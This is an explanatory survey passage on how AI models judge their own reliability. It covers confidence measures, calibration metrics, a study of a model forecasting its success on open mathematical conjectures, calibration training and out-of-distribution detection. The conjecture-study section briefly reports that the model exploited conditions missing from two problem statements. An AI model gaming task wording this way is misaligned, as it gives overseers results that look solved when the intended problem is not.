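Under the independence requirement proposed by the philosopher David Christensen, a person judging who is more likely to be right in a disagreement must set aside the reasoning in dispute. Suppose two friends divide a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 each while the other gets $45. The first might reason that the answer is $43, so her friend has made a mistake, and she is evidently the better calculator. This is another case of bootstrapping, and the requirement rules it out because it relies on the disputed calculation. She may still consider how often each of them has been right before, or whether one of them is tired.

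The requirement can't be that she set aside all her reasoning at once, because she would have nothing left to judge with. She needs a check that is separate from the disputed calculation, and a single mind can sometimes provide one. For example, she could add up five shares of $43 and compare the sum with the total on the bill.

Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Humble Superintelligence*, suggests that an advanced AI system could stay humble by imagining another such system with a contrary view. A professor who knows far more about Kant than the students do can similarly stay humble by imagining an expert philosopher who disagrees.

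An imagined expert's disagreement is not evidence of error, because the professor can imagine a dissenter for a true belief as easily as for a false one. A real expert's disagreement is evidence because that expert might have agreed. If the professor lowers their confidence in every belief by the same amount because someone could dispute it, they may become better calibrated, but they will be no better at telling which beliefs are wrong.

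The imagined expert's arguments can be more useful. While looking for an objection, the professor may remember a passage in Kant that they had overlooked. A model that has answered 1942 might likewise recall the date of Pearl Harbor when it tries to argue for another year. The objection helps in these cases because the reasoner already had the information but hadn't used it. An imagined expert can't supply missing information. If red and green lamps produce the same grey picture, the expert has only that picture to argue from and can't tell which lamp produced it.

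Schwitzgebel also points out that the only way to predict what another advanced system would do may be to carry out all of its reasoning. A rough model of such a system would therefore probably reflect the assumptions of whoever made the model. A full simulation could disagree for independent reasons, but to build one, the first system would need to know how the other works, which it may be unable to learn from its own resources. Schwitzgebel thinks it is even better to include real systems with different views in the discussion.

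## What a model's confidence reveals about its errors

A system can't establish its own reliability by checking its own answers, but people who have the correct answers can measure how well its confidence predicts its errors. The results vary widely. In 2026, researchers found that closely related OpenAI models were almost perfectly calibrated on one task and overconfident by 51 percentage points on another.

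### Three ways to read confidence

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a probability for each one. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives a confidence score, and the user doesn't need to know the correct answer to compute it. But the score measures how likely the model was to write those exact words, which can differ somewhat from how likely the answer is to be right. If the model splits its probability between "1941" and "December 1941", both answers score low even though they agree on the year.

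P(True) is a method for estimating a model's confidence in its own answer. It shows the model the answer, asks whether the answer is true, and reads the probability of the token "True". It needs no labeled data, but companies often don't let users see token probabilities.

Anyone can ask a model to state its confidence as a percentage, without needing labeled answers. For example, *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked for a whole number from 0 to 100 with each multiple-choice question, and explained that 25 meant guessing among the four options. But the model generates this number as text, like the rest of its answer, so the number depends on how the user asks. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) reworded the request and had two models rate the same 99 answers again. The ratings moved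 by 4 to 8 points on average, and between 4% and 9% of the answers crossed a threshold of 80%.

The third approach uses the model's activations, the thousands of numbers that each layer computes while producing an answer. A simple classifier called a probe uses these numbers to estimate the probability that the answer is right. A typical probe computes σ(w·h + b), where *h* is the list of activations, *w* gives each one a weight, *b* is a constant, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. In two of the three models that *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) examined, *h* has 4,096 entries.

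Training a probe requires external labels, because its weights are fitted to answers that someone has marked. The probes in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) learn either from whether each answer was right or from how often the model was right in 50 attempts at the same question. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) used 600 marked examples per subject and found linear probes better calibrated than small neural networks. A trained probe needs no further labels, so it counts as an internal check. It can also run before the model answers, as in *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), where probes predict success from the activations at the end of the prompt.

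Probes can detect errors that the model's own answer doesn't reveal. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), a probe gave the right verdict on 63% of the 82 items that a small model got wrong. But its overall accuracy was 95.0%, only slightly higher than the model's 93.2%. These figures imply that the probe corrected about 52 errors but was wrong on about 30 items that the model got right.

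A probe's advantage over the model's stated percentage can also be small. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compared the two on forecasting questions, leaving out cases where the model's written reasoning already contained a draft answer. For GLM-4.7-Flash, the probe's AUROC was 0.055 higher (95% interval −0.006 to 0.111), so there may have been no real difference. A probe did improve the ranking for a related model, GLM-4.5-Air.

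### The Brier score and expected calibration error

Two measures appear in most studies of confidence. Let *pᵢ* be the confidence in answer *i*, and let *yᵢ* be 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For *N* answers, the Brier score is the average squared difference:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Zero is perfect, and a model that gives 50% to everything scores 0.25.

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bands by confidence, such as 80% to 90%. If band *k* contains *nₖ* answers with average confidence *p̄ₖ*, and a share *ȳₖ* of them are right, then:

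ECE = Σ (nₖ/N) × |p̄ₖ − ȳₖ|

ECE measures only calibration, while the Brier score also rewards discrimination. The two models that each got 70 of 100 questions right both have an ECE of zero. The one that gave every answer 70% confidence has a Brier score of 0.21, and the one that gave 90% to some answers and 40% to others has a better score of 0.15.

ECE also depends on the choice of bands. Suppose a model assigns 81% confidence to 50 answers, of which 45 are right, and 89% to another 50, of which 40 are right. With a single band from 80% to 90%, the average confidence and the share of right answers are both 85%, so the ECE is zero. With bands narrow enough to separate the two groups, the ECE is 0.09, and we can see that the model was less accurate when it was more confident.

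### The 100-conjecture study

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to predict which open problems in mathematics it could settle. Open problems have no published answers to recall, so the model had to judge whether it could work out the answers itself.

On 12 August 2026, the model listed 100 conjectures in geometric analysis, a field that uses calculus to study curved shapes and spaces. Half were little known and half moderately well known. It included only those it thought it had at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving, and gave each a probability of success. It then worked on all of them until 1 September, using web search, computation and several copies of itself in parallel. Each solution has a proof in Lean, and other models checked that the formal statement matched the original conjecture.

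Khaitan and colleagues removed 13 problems from the main analysis. Eight had solutions before the forecasts, including five that the model had wrongly listed as open, and three had no clear true-or-false answer. In the other two, the question left out conditions and the model exploited the omission.

For the remaining 87 problems, the model's average forecast was 61.7%, or about 54 solutions, but it found only nine (10.3%). Its ECE was 0.513, and its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than forecasting 50% for every problem would have given.

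| Forecast | Problems | Average forecast | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 | 0% |

The model was overconfident in every band, but its success rate rose with its forecasts for forecasts up to 89%. The AUROC was 0.714, so a random solved problem had a higher forecast than a random unsolved one about 71% of the time. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems that it rated at 75% or more (24%), and 5 of the other 70 (7%). A mathematician with a limited budget would have done well to start with the problems that the model rated highest.

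When the model gave a problem a high forecast, it could often reduce the problem to a simpler question, but then couldn't answer that question. For example, it turned the problem rated at 90% into a set of inequalities that it failed to prove.

Someone who has seen the table could treat a forecast in the fifties as a 5% chance and one in the eighties as a 38% chance. This would make the forecasts much better calibrated, but the correction relies on external labels. Before the test, nothing in the forecasts showed that they were about six times too high.

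The evidence for the ranking is weaker than the evidence for the overconfidence. Five of the nine solved problems fall into two groups, each with closely related solutions. Khaitan and colleagues recalculated the AUROC for the 92 problems that were open at the time of the forecasts, treating related problems as a unit. The 95% interval ran from 0.41 to 0.91, which includes 0.5, the value expected from guessing. The model solved only one of the better-known conjectures, to which it had given the minimum forecast of 50%. Khaitan and colleagues also don't specify how much computation went into each problem. If more went into the problems the model rated highly, the forecasts helped bring about the results they were meant to predict.

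Because the model picked the problems, the study can't show how accurate its forecasts below 50% would be. Those might be accurate even though its higher forecasts were too high. The model was still overconfident, since a calibrated model's 60% forecasts should come true about 60% of the time, regardless of its forecasts for other problems. The study tested only one model in one field of mathematics.

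### Why results differ by task and model

A related model did far better with photographs. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, asked 19 models whether each of 198 portraits was real or AI-generated. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.8%, and its average confidence was only 0.1 points higher. (The full title adds "but not their calibration", which refers to a tendency to favour one answer, "real" or "AI", over the other.)

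The portrait study also shows how quickly models can change. Most of the 14 models tested in June were overconfident, and the worst, Llama 4 Maverick, averaged 87.5% confidence but scored 58.3%. The five newer models tested in July had average confidence within six points of their accuracy. Their confidence was also more informative. GPT-5.6 Sol was 8.5 points more confident when it was right than when it was wrong, while for most of the June models the difference was less than two points in either direction.

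The same GPT-5.6 Sol was much too confident when it had to find facts in documents. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested six leading models on 41 questions about a folder of invented financial documents, asking each question three times. When the folder held only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was 98.5%, but only 82.9% of its answers were right. Its confidence was at least 90% on every answer, so a user who double-checked only answers below 90% would have missed all 21 errors. When irrelevant documents were added, its average confidence in its surest answers barely changed, at 98.4%, and 81.4% of those answers were right.

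Claude Fable 5 took the same test, and its most confident answers were almost perfectly calibrated when it had only the relevant documents (94.5% confidence, 94.8% right). Its lower confidence ratings were less reliable. Only 13 of the 20 answers it rated between 80% and 89% were right.

Some of this overconfidence may come from grading mistakes, since a right answer given with high confidence counts as a confident error if it is marked wrong. The automatic grader in Sánchez's audit rejected some right answers because of their form, such as "$8.4M" in place of "$8.4 million". With irrelevant documents in the folder, 72% of the six models' wrong answers had a stated confidence of 80% or more, but a provisional regrading lowered that share to about 50%. Meyer and colleagues found similar grading mistakes when they checked every supposed error by hand, and their corrections raised one model's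 accuracy from 86% to 91%.

Models also don't lower their confidence enough on hard tasks. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, asked three models to predict, before starting, whether they would complete command-line tasks. All three were overconfident. On a harder set of tasks they lowered their forecasts, but their success rates fell further, so their overconfidence grew by two or three points. This may partly explain why OpenAI's models did so well with portraits and so badly with conjectures. Another possible reason is that the model made its conjecture forecasts before the attempt, when it had no proof to examine.

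Weaker models tend to be more overconfident. On the easier tasks in Suvarna and colleagues' study, GLM-5.2's forecasts were 13 points too high, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B's were 38 points too high. For one task, both models predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none, so the smaller model's forecast can't have reflected its own ability.

The gap between models is also wide in ConfidenceBench, in which ffrench-Constant and colleagues put 200 unpublished questions to 15 mostly older models. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, both 0.103, and the one human volunteer scored 0.105 with internet access and a minute per question. Guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence would score 0.1875, and five models did worse. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 even though it got 55% of the questions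 right. Nearly all its confidence ratings were close to 25% or above 80%, and they were only weakly related to whether it was right.

Some of these questions, such as what colour a particular kiosk in Madrid was on 1 April 2026, could be answered only by someone who had been there. Models typically assigned their answers 25% confidence, and the strongest models were right more often than that. Confidence is a good guide to likely errors in such cases because it is obvious from the question that the model probably lacks the information.

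### Training for calibration

Early work showed that models have some knowledge of their own limits. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues studied P(True), a model's estimate of the chance that an answer it has proposed is correct, and P(IK), its estimate, made before proposing an answer, of the chance that it knows the answer. Developers have since looked for ways to make a model's stated confidence match its accuracy.

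One obstacle is the usual reward in reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model tries many answers and becomes more likely to give those that earn a reward. If a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, a wrong guess scores the same as "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare models to students who guess in an exam, and argue that most benchmarks encourage guessing. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) also predicts that this kind of reward will make a model overconfident.

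*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) changes the reward so that a model loses points when its confidence doesn't match whether its answer is right. With the Brier score as the penalty, the reward is y − (q − y)², where *q* is the confidence the model gives with its answer, and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. If the model states 100%, its expected reward is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If it states 60%, the expected penalty falls to 0.24, so the expected reward rises to 0.36. In general, if an answer has probability *π* of being right, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating *π*, which gives *π*². Since *π*² grows with *π*, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

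Not every penalty works. Logarithmic scoring also rewards accurate probabilities, but it punishes uncertainty more heavily. An answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, so the model would do better by deliberately giving a wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0%, which would earn zero. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that the proof for this method therefore covers only a particular class of scoring rules.

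Later methods build on the same idea. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses a model's stated confidence in its reasoning as well as its confidence in the final answer. *SanSi* (2026) has a model choose among listed options, then takes the usual reward and subtracts the probability the model gave to its choice. A wrong answer therefore earns a lower reward when the model was surer of it. Compared with ordinary training on the correct answers, this lowered the ECE by 0.006 to 0.029 in all three runs and left accuracy about the same.

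All these methods use external labels during training. The trained model can then report its confidence without them. But training can't teach a model to distinguish cases that look identical to it, such as the red and green lamps in a grey picture, and its stated confidence may be wrong for questions unlike those in the training data.

### Calibration within groups

A model can be well calibrated on average but badly calibrated on one kind of input, as the multilingual model was in its answers about dates and times. The portrait study may contain another example. GPT-5.6 Sol recognised 94% of the AI portraits made by Imagen 3 but only 80% of those made by ChatGPT-4o. If its confidence on both sets was near its overall average of 93%, it was overconfident by about 13 points on the ChatGPT-4o portraits, even though its overall gap between confidence and accuracy was close to zero.

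Multicalibration is a stricter standard that guards against this. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) credits the idea to Hébert-Johnson and colleagues (2018). Multicalibration uses a fixed class of tests, each of which picks out a group of inputs, such as questions about medicine. A model is multicalibrated if, within every group, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right, and likewise for every other confidence level. The groups may overlap, and a test may use the model's internal states as well as the question.

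Suppose a model gives 80% confidence to each of 100 answers, 50 about chemistry and 50 about law. It gets 48 of the chemistry answers and 32 of the law answers right, so 80% are right overall and the model looks calibrated. If the class includes tests for chemistry and law, someone with labels can raise the confidence to 96% for chemistry and lower it to 64% for law. Each correction reduces the Brier score by the group's share of the answers times the square of the gap, here 0.5 × 0.16² = 0.0128. The score can't fall below zero, so after a limited number of large corrections, no test in the class will find a large gap.

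Groups outside the class have no such protection. Suppose ten of the law answers are about maritime law and only one of them is right. If no test picks out maritime law, the confidence for those ten answers stays at 64% rather than falling to 10%. Including every possible group would solve this in principle, but each question would then be its own group, and checking them all would require a label for every question.

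Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *MCGrad*, say that practitioners struggle to specify by hand which groups to include. Some groups, such as languages, are easy to name. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) finds that a model's last layer gives the best-calibrated confidence in English, while slightly earlier layers do better in nearly every other language. It is harder to keep confidence calibrated on kinds of question that nobody has thought to treat as a separate group.

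In *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) look for such groups automatically. For each marked answer, they calculate *y* − *p*, which is negative when the model was too sure. They train a small network to place inputs with similar errors close together, then average the errors within each neighbourhood. A negative average indicates overconfidence in that neighbourhood, and a positive one indicates underconfidence.

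The test covered 12 models on four datasets, for 48 combinations. In 18 of them, the worse of the overconfident and underconfident regions had a calibration error at least 0.06 higher than the model as a whole. On average, that region contained 41% of the test examples. In several model families, calibration varied more across kinds of input in larger models.

This method finds groups that nobody named, but it needs several answers marked right or wrong in each neighbourhood, because a single wrong answer isn't enough to tell whether the model was overconfident or unlucky. It can therefore miss a small or unusual group.

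### Errors that leave no sign of doubt

A confidence score is most useful when it shows that a model is unsure. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, separated such cases from confident errors. They asked two small open models factual questions and reworded each question up to 30 times. They called a wrong answer to the original question a "semantic illusion" if some rewording produced the right answer, and a "confabulation" if every version produced a confident wrong answer. They counted the remaining errors, where the model was never right but expressed doubt at least once, as expressed uncertainty.

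Allowing the models to say "I don't know" reduced confabulations from 36% of errors to 4% and raised expressed uncertainty from 2% to 32%. In many of the errors that had looked confident, the models were unsure but had no way to say so under the earlier instructions.

Seven detectors based on uncertainty missed an average of 50% of the remaining confabulations, compared with 31% of the cases where the model had expressed doubt. Performance varied widely among the detectors. Those that relied on the model's words did worst on confabulations, and those that read its internal states did best.

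*Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (2025) attributes such errors to false information the model has learned, for example the wrong year for the United States' entry into the Second World War. A probe could still flag the wrong answer, but only if the labeled answers it was trained on included errors that leave a similar pattern in the activations.

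## Detecting inputs unlike the training data

A model may also be wrong because nothing in its training resembled the question. Out-of-distribution detectors look for inputs that differ from the training data. These detectors need examples of familiar inputs, but they count as internal checks because nobody has to mark the model's answers right or wrong.

Miani's doctoral thesis, *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026), describes the first fatal accident involving an autonomous vehicle, whose software mistook the side of a white truck for bright sky. A car that could measure its own uncertainty might have avoided the crash. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) reports that regulators such as the European Union Aviation Safety Agency have stressed the need for detectors that flag inputs unlike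 the training data.

### Scores and thresholds

A detector computes a score for each input and flags it if the score falls beyond a threshold. Designers usually set the threshold using only familiar inputs, because they don't know what the unfamiliar ones will look like.

The simplest score is the highest probability that a classifier gives to any class. Suppose a classifier tells cats from dogs, and its designers run it on 1,000 new photos of cats and dogs. The highest probability is at least 80% for 950 of them, so the designers flag anything below 80%. This sets the false-alarm rate, the share of familiar inputs flagged, at 5%. They then try 200 photos of other animals. The detector flags 160 of these unfamiliar inputs and misses the other 40, or 20%.

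Most of the detector's flags may still be false alarms. If 100 of the next 10,000 photos show other animals, it will flag about 80 of those and about 495 of the 9,900 photos of cats and dogs, so about one flag in seven will be right.

Another common score measures how far an input's representation lies from those of the training examples. Let φ(x) be the representation of input x, μ_c the average representation of class c, and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how much representations vary within a class. The score, based on the Mahalanobis distance, is:

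min over c of (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)

With a single feature, the detector's score is the squared number of standard deviations to the nearest class average. Suppose dogs average 10 on some feature and cats average 30, both with a standard deviation of 2. A fox at 20 is five standard deviations from either average, so it scores 25. If the feature follows a bell curve within each class, a threshold of 3.84 wrongly flags about 5% of dogs and cats. At that threshold, the detector flags the fox but accepts a wolf at 11 as a dog, because the wolf scores only 0.25.

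The third main score comes from a generative model, which learns to produce data like its training data. Many of these models can also compute how likely they are to produce a given input, and the detector flags inputs with a low likelihood.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

An unfamiliar input doesn't always lead to a wrong answer, and a familiar one doesn't always lead to a right answer. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, illustrate this with a classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. The classifier got 93.7% of new photos right, and 80.4% after the researchers brightened them by a factor of two. For 1,000 photos of each type, those rates would give:

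| | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar (original photos) | 937 | 63 |
| Unfamiliar (brightened photos) | 804 | 196 |

A perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would flag all the brightened photos and none of the originals. It would catch 196 of the 259 errors and miss the other 63, or 24%. It would also flag 804 correct answers.

It is unclear whether the brightened photos should count as unfamiliar. Accuracy falls to 55.2% at a brightness factor of three and to 37.9% at four, but the data don't determine the factor at which a photo becomes unfamiliar.

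Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar images in 54 tests by using the true source of each image. In some tests, the unfamiliar images showed kinds of object that the classifier had no label for, so it misclassified all of them. The detector still missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors in at least half of these tests, because the classifier also made mistakes on familiar images. The detector missed more when the unfamiliar images were distorted or altered by an attacker.

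Errors on familiar inputs can be systematic. If a model's training text repeats a popular myth thousands of times, a question about the myth will be very familiar, and the model may confidently give the wrong answer. A better detector of unfamiliar inputs would not catch this error, because it would classify the question as familiar more reliably.

According to *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026), several earlier studies found that tuning a detector to find unfamiliar inputs can make it worse at finding errors. Guérin and colleagues recommend judging detectors by how many of the model's errors they catch. When they defined normal inputs using only the training images that the classifier got right, the share of errors one detector caught rose from 75% to 77%. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) reports that most evaluations still treat familiar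 and unfamiliar inputs separately.

### Two early failures

Generative models can fail to detect unfamiliar inputs, although they once looked like a natural solution because they estimate how likely each input is. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a model called Glow on the CIFAR-10 photographs and then tested it on photographs of house numbers. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where lower means more likely. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 and the house numbers 2.389, so the model rated the unfamiliar images as more likely on average. Each image contains 3,072 values, so the average gap is about 3,300 bits, equivalent to a likelihood about 2³³⁰⁰ times as high.

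The researchers got the same result when they trained models on pictures of clothing and tested them on handwritten digits, and when they used two other types of generative model. *Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (2022) reports an AUROC of 0.165 for one such model on the clothing and digits, far worse than guessing. The paper's method raised this to 0.909.

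Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) found in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* that models like Glow learn how neighbouring pixels relate, which reveals little about what a picture shows. Other researchers suggested that even a perfect model might rate unfamiliar images as more likely than familiar ones. For example, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely single sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads. Nobody should expect to see that sequence, but a detector that flags only unlikely sequences would let it pass.

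Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, doubt that this explains the house numbers. No one collecting more photographs of the CIFAR-10 kind would expect to find a house number among them, so a perfect model would give house numbers a likelihood of zero. They think it more plausible that the models estimated the likelihoods wrongly.

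The other classic failure is that ordinary classifiers can be highly confident about inputs far from their training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) explains how this happens in a very common type of neural network. A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions and computes a linear function in each. An input that moves ever further from the origin in one direction eventually enters a region that extends forever, where the gap between the scores of different classes normally grows in proportion to the distance.

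For example, suppose two classes have scores of 2t and t at distance t. The network's confidence in the first class is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), which is 73% at a distance of 1 and more than 99.99% at a distance of 10. Hein and colleagues proved that confidence approaches 100% as distance grows in almost every direction, as long as no two classes have scores with identical slopes in any region, a condition they consider very weak. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a standard remedy for overconfidence, only increases the distance needed to reach the same confidence.

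The theorem applies only when inputs can grow without limit, so it doesn't apply directly to images, whose pixels have a maximum brightness. It also doesn't limit every possible system, since Hein and colleagues proved that another type of network, whose scores fade with distance from the training examples, gives nearly equal probabilities to all classes for inputs far from those examples. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) fixes the overconfidence of ReLU networks by adding an extra class, whose score grows with the square of the network's features and therefore overtakes the other scores far from the data.

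### What a detector can learn from familiar inputs

A detector can't work well against every possible source of unfamiliar inputs. Suppose the familiar inputs are rolls of a fair die, and the unfamiliar ones come from a die that always lands on three. A likelihood score is 1/6 for every roll, so it can't distinguish the two dice. A detector that flagged every three would detect this die but miss one that always landed on five.

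Zhang and colleagues prove that, for any score that gives some different inputs the same value, there is an unfamiliar source whose scores have the same distribution as those of the familiar data. A detector using that score flags both equally often, so it does no better than guessing. The proof assumes that the detector judges one input at a time. Judging many inputs together could reveal some such sources, just as a long run of threes would reveal a loaded die when a single three would not.

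In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) ask what a detector can learn if it doesn't have to handle every possibility. They consider a collection of pairs, each with a familiar source of inputs and an unfamiliar one. They call detection learnable if a single training method works for every pair in the collection, meaning that its error rate approaches the lowest its class of rules allows for that pair as it receives more examples from the familiar source.

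Detection isn't learnable if the collection contains every possible pair of familiar and unfamiliar input sources. One obstacle is that both sources in a pair may be able to produce the same input. The best way to classify that input then depends on how often unfamiliar inputs occur, and the training examples contain no information about that.

Even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, Fang and colleagues prove that detection is not learnable for many standard classes of rules, including neural networks of a fixed size when the number of possible inputs is infinite. However many familiar examples the detector has seen, the unfamiliar inputs might lie in the gaps between them.

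With a finite number of possible inputs and no overlap, a large enough network can learn to detect unfamiliar ones. Digital images meet the first condition, but there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible colour images of the size used in CIFAR-10, so the result may be of little practical help. If the collection contains only finitely many familiar sources, detection is learnable exactly when one rule can do nearly as well as possible on each familiar source and all the unfamiliar sources paired with it. (This result assumes that inputs lie within a bounded range.)

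Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relax the definition of learnability by letting the number of examples needed depend on the source. They show that detection can still be impossible even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, which disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. But if there is always a minimum distance between unfamiliar inputs and familiar ones, a simple rule can detect the unfamiliar ones.

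Suppose inputs are numbers, and no unfamiliar number lies within 0.5 of a familiar one. After training on 1.0, 1.3 and 1.9, a detector can accept everything from 0.5 to 2.4 and flag the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as it trains on more examples.

| Assumption about familiar and unfamiliar inputs | Is detection learnable? |
|---|---|
| None | No |
| They never overlap | Not in general |
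| They never overlap, and the number of possible inputs is finite | Yes, with a large enough network |
| They are always at least a fixed distance apart | Yes |
| They never overlap, and the density of one of them varies smoothly | Yes |

The guarantee holds only if the assumption is true. If unfamiliar numbers can come within 0.1 of familiar ones, the detector will accept some of them without warning, and giving it more examples of familiar numbers won't help. The learner that wrongly assumed a threshold rule had the same problem.

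*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) shows that, even with access to the new inputs, no method can always estimate a model's accuracy on them without labels or assumptions about what has changed. For example, a hospital may start to see more X-rays with a certain shadow. If a disease that causes the shadow has become more common, the shadow is now a more reliable sign of that disease. If the hospital is seeing more patients with such shadows, whatever the cause, the shadow may be no more reliable than before. It is impossible to tell from the X-rays alone which has happened.

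### Whether standard detectors answer the wrong question

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual scores don't measure whether an input is unfamiliar. A low top probability means that a classifier is unsure which of its classes fits, and a large distance from the training data means that the input's representation is unusual. These scores can therefore miss inputs from a new source and flag familiar ones.

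In one test, researchers trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, and then showed it dogs. Training had never required the network to tell cats from dogs, and its representations of the two overlapped heavily, a case of feature collapse. A detector based on Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

The problem also affects larger models. Li and colleagues tested 14 models trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Detectors that used scores based on the models' outputs, set to accept 95% of familiar photographs, also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average. Randomly accepting 95% of all photographs would let through 95% of the unfamiliar ones, so the scores contained some information about which photographs were unfamiliar.

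They did worse with text. BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, accepted more than 95% of the examples from one new dataset and more than 92% from a second, which is about as bad as accepting examples at random. But the first dataset tests the same kind of judgment that BART had learned, so BART may have answered many of those examples correctly. Accepting them doesn't necessarily mean that it failed to detect errors.

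To find out how much information the representations contained, Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images. Even with the largest network, which was trained on images from across the internet, no detector using its representations could reduce the error to 5% on a difficult test. Ordinary detectors did much worse than the classifier, partly because the relevant features couldn't be identified without examples of the unfamiliar images. The networks therefore contained some useful information that these detectors did not use.

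Giving a network unfamiliar examples during training has drawbacks. Li and colleagues found that training a network to be unsure about unfamiliar images improved detection in most tests, but lowered its accuracy on distorted versions of familiar images by more than 10%. They also trained a network to sort images into keyboards, porcupines and "anything else", using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the last class. It later recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar but had trouble with hamsters and mice.

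Miani's thesis describes a different method and reports state-of-the-art detection in large models. The method randomly changes a network's weights, but only in directions that barely change its answers on the training data. If the changed networks give different answers to a new input, the training data didn't determine the answer. This resembles the learner that abstains when the rules that fit its examples disagree. The method can still miss an unfamiliar input if the changed networks all give the same wrong answer.

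A detector's success on one test is a poor guide to its success on another. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) reports that the ranking of detectors changes with the dataset, the type of network and the training method. These changes are partly predictable, and the paper uses measurements of a model's representations to recommend detectors without needing any unfamiliar examples.

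### Language models and agents

It is hard to say which inputs are unlike the training data of a language model trained on much of the web. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) describes the boundary as blurry. For example, the model can't have read about last week's election, but a question about it looks much like thousands of earlier questions about elections.

Researchers often choose for themselves which questions count as unfamiliar. *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) treats one set of science questions as familiar, two other sets of science questions as a small change, and questions on law and medicine as a large one. But a language model's training data probably includes a lot about law and medicine. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trains a small model from scratch on computer-generated stories, which should contain no typos, and then adds typos to its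 inputs. This makes it clear what is unfamiliar to the small model, but commercial models are trained on text that contains typos.

*OODBench* (2026) tests models that answer questions about images. GPT-4o, now an old model, got 86.7% right on ordinary images, 74.9% on one set of unfamiliar images and 58.9% on a harder set. A detector that flagged every image in the first unfamiliar set would have rejected about three right answers for every wrong one and missed all the errors on ordinary images.

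Agents add another difficulty because a single task can involve many actions, and a mistake may occur at any point. *TrajAD* (2026) trained a model to find mistakes in records of agents' work. After training on mathematics, reasoning, coding and web tasks, the model scored 83.1% at detecting mistakes in tasks in physical environments, an area it had not been trained on. It scored 38.3% on a stricter measure that also required locating the mistake. Because the detector was separate from the agents, these results don't show how well an agent could detect its own mistakes.

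An agent that notices something unfamiliar must also respond to it. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) took tasks that agents had completed using a computer's command line and identified an assumption behind each successful strategy, such as how a tool behaves. The researchers then made that assumption false but kept the task solvable. Encountering the change didn't by itself explain whether an agent recovered. Training on altered tasks helped agents handle changes they hadn't seen before, and some of the improvement carried over to another set of command-line tasks.

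## Repeated sampling and self-review

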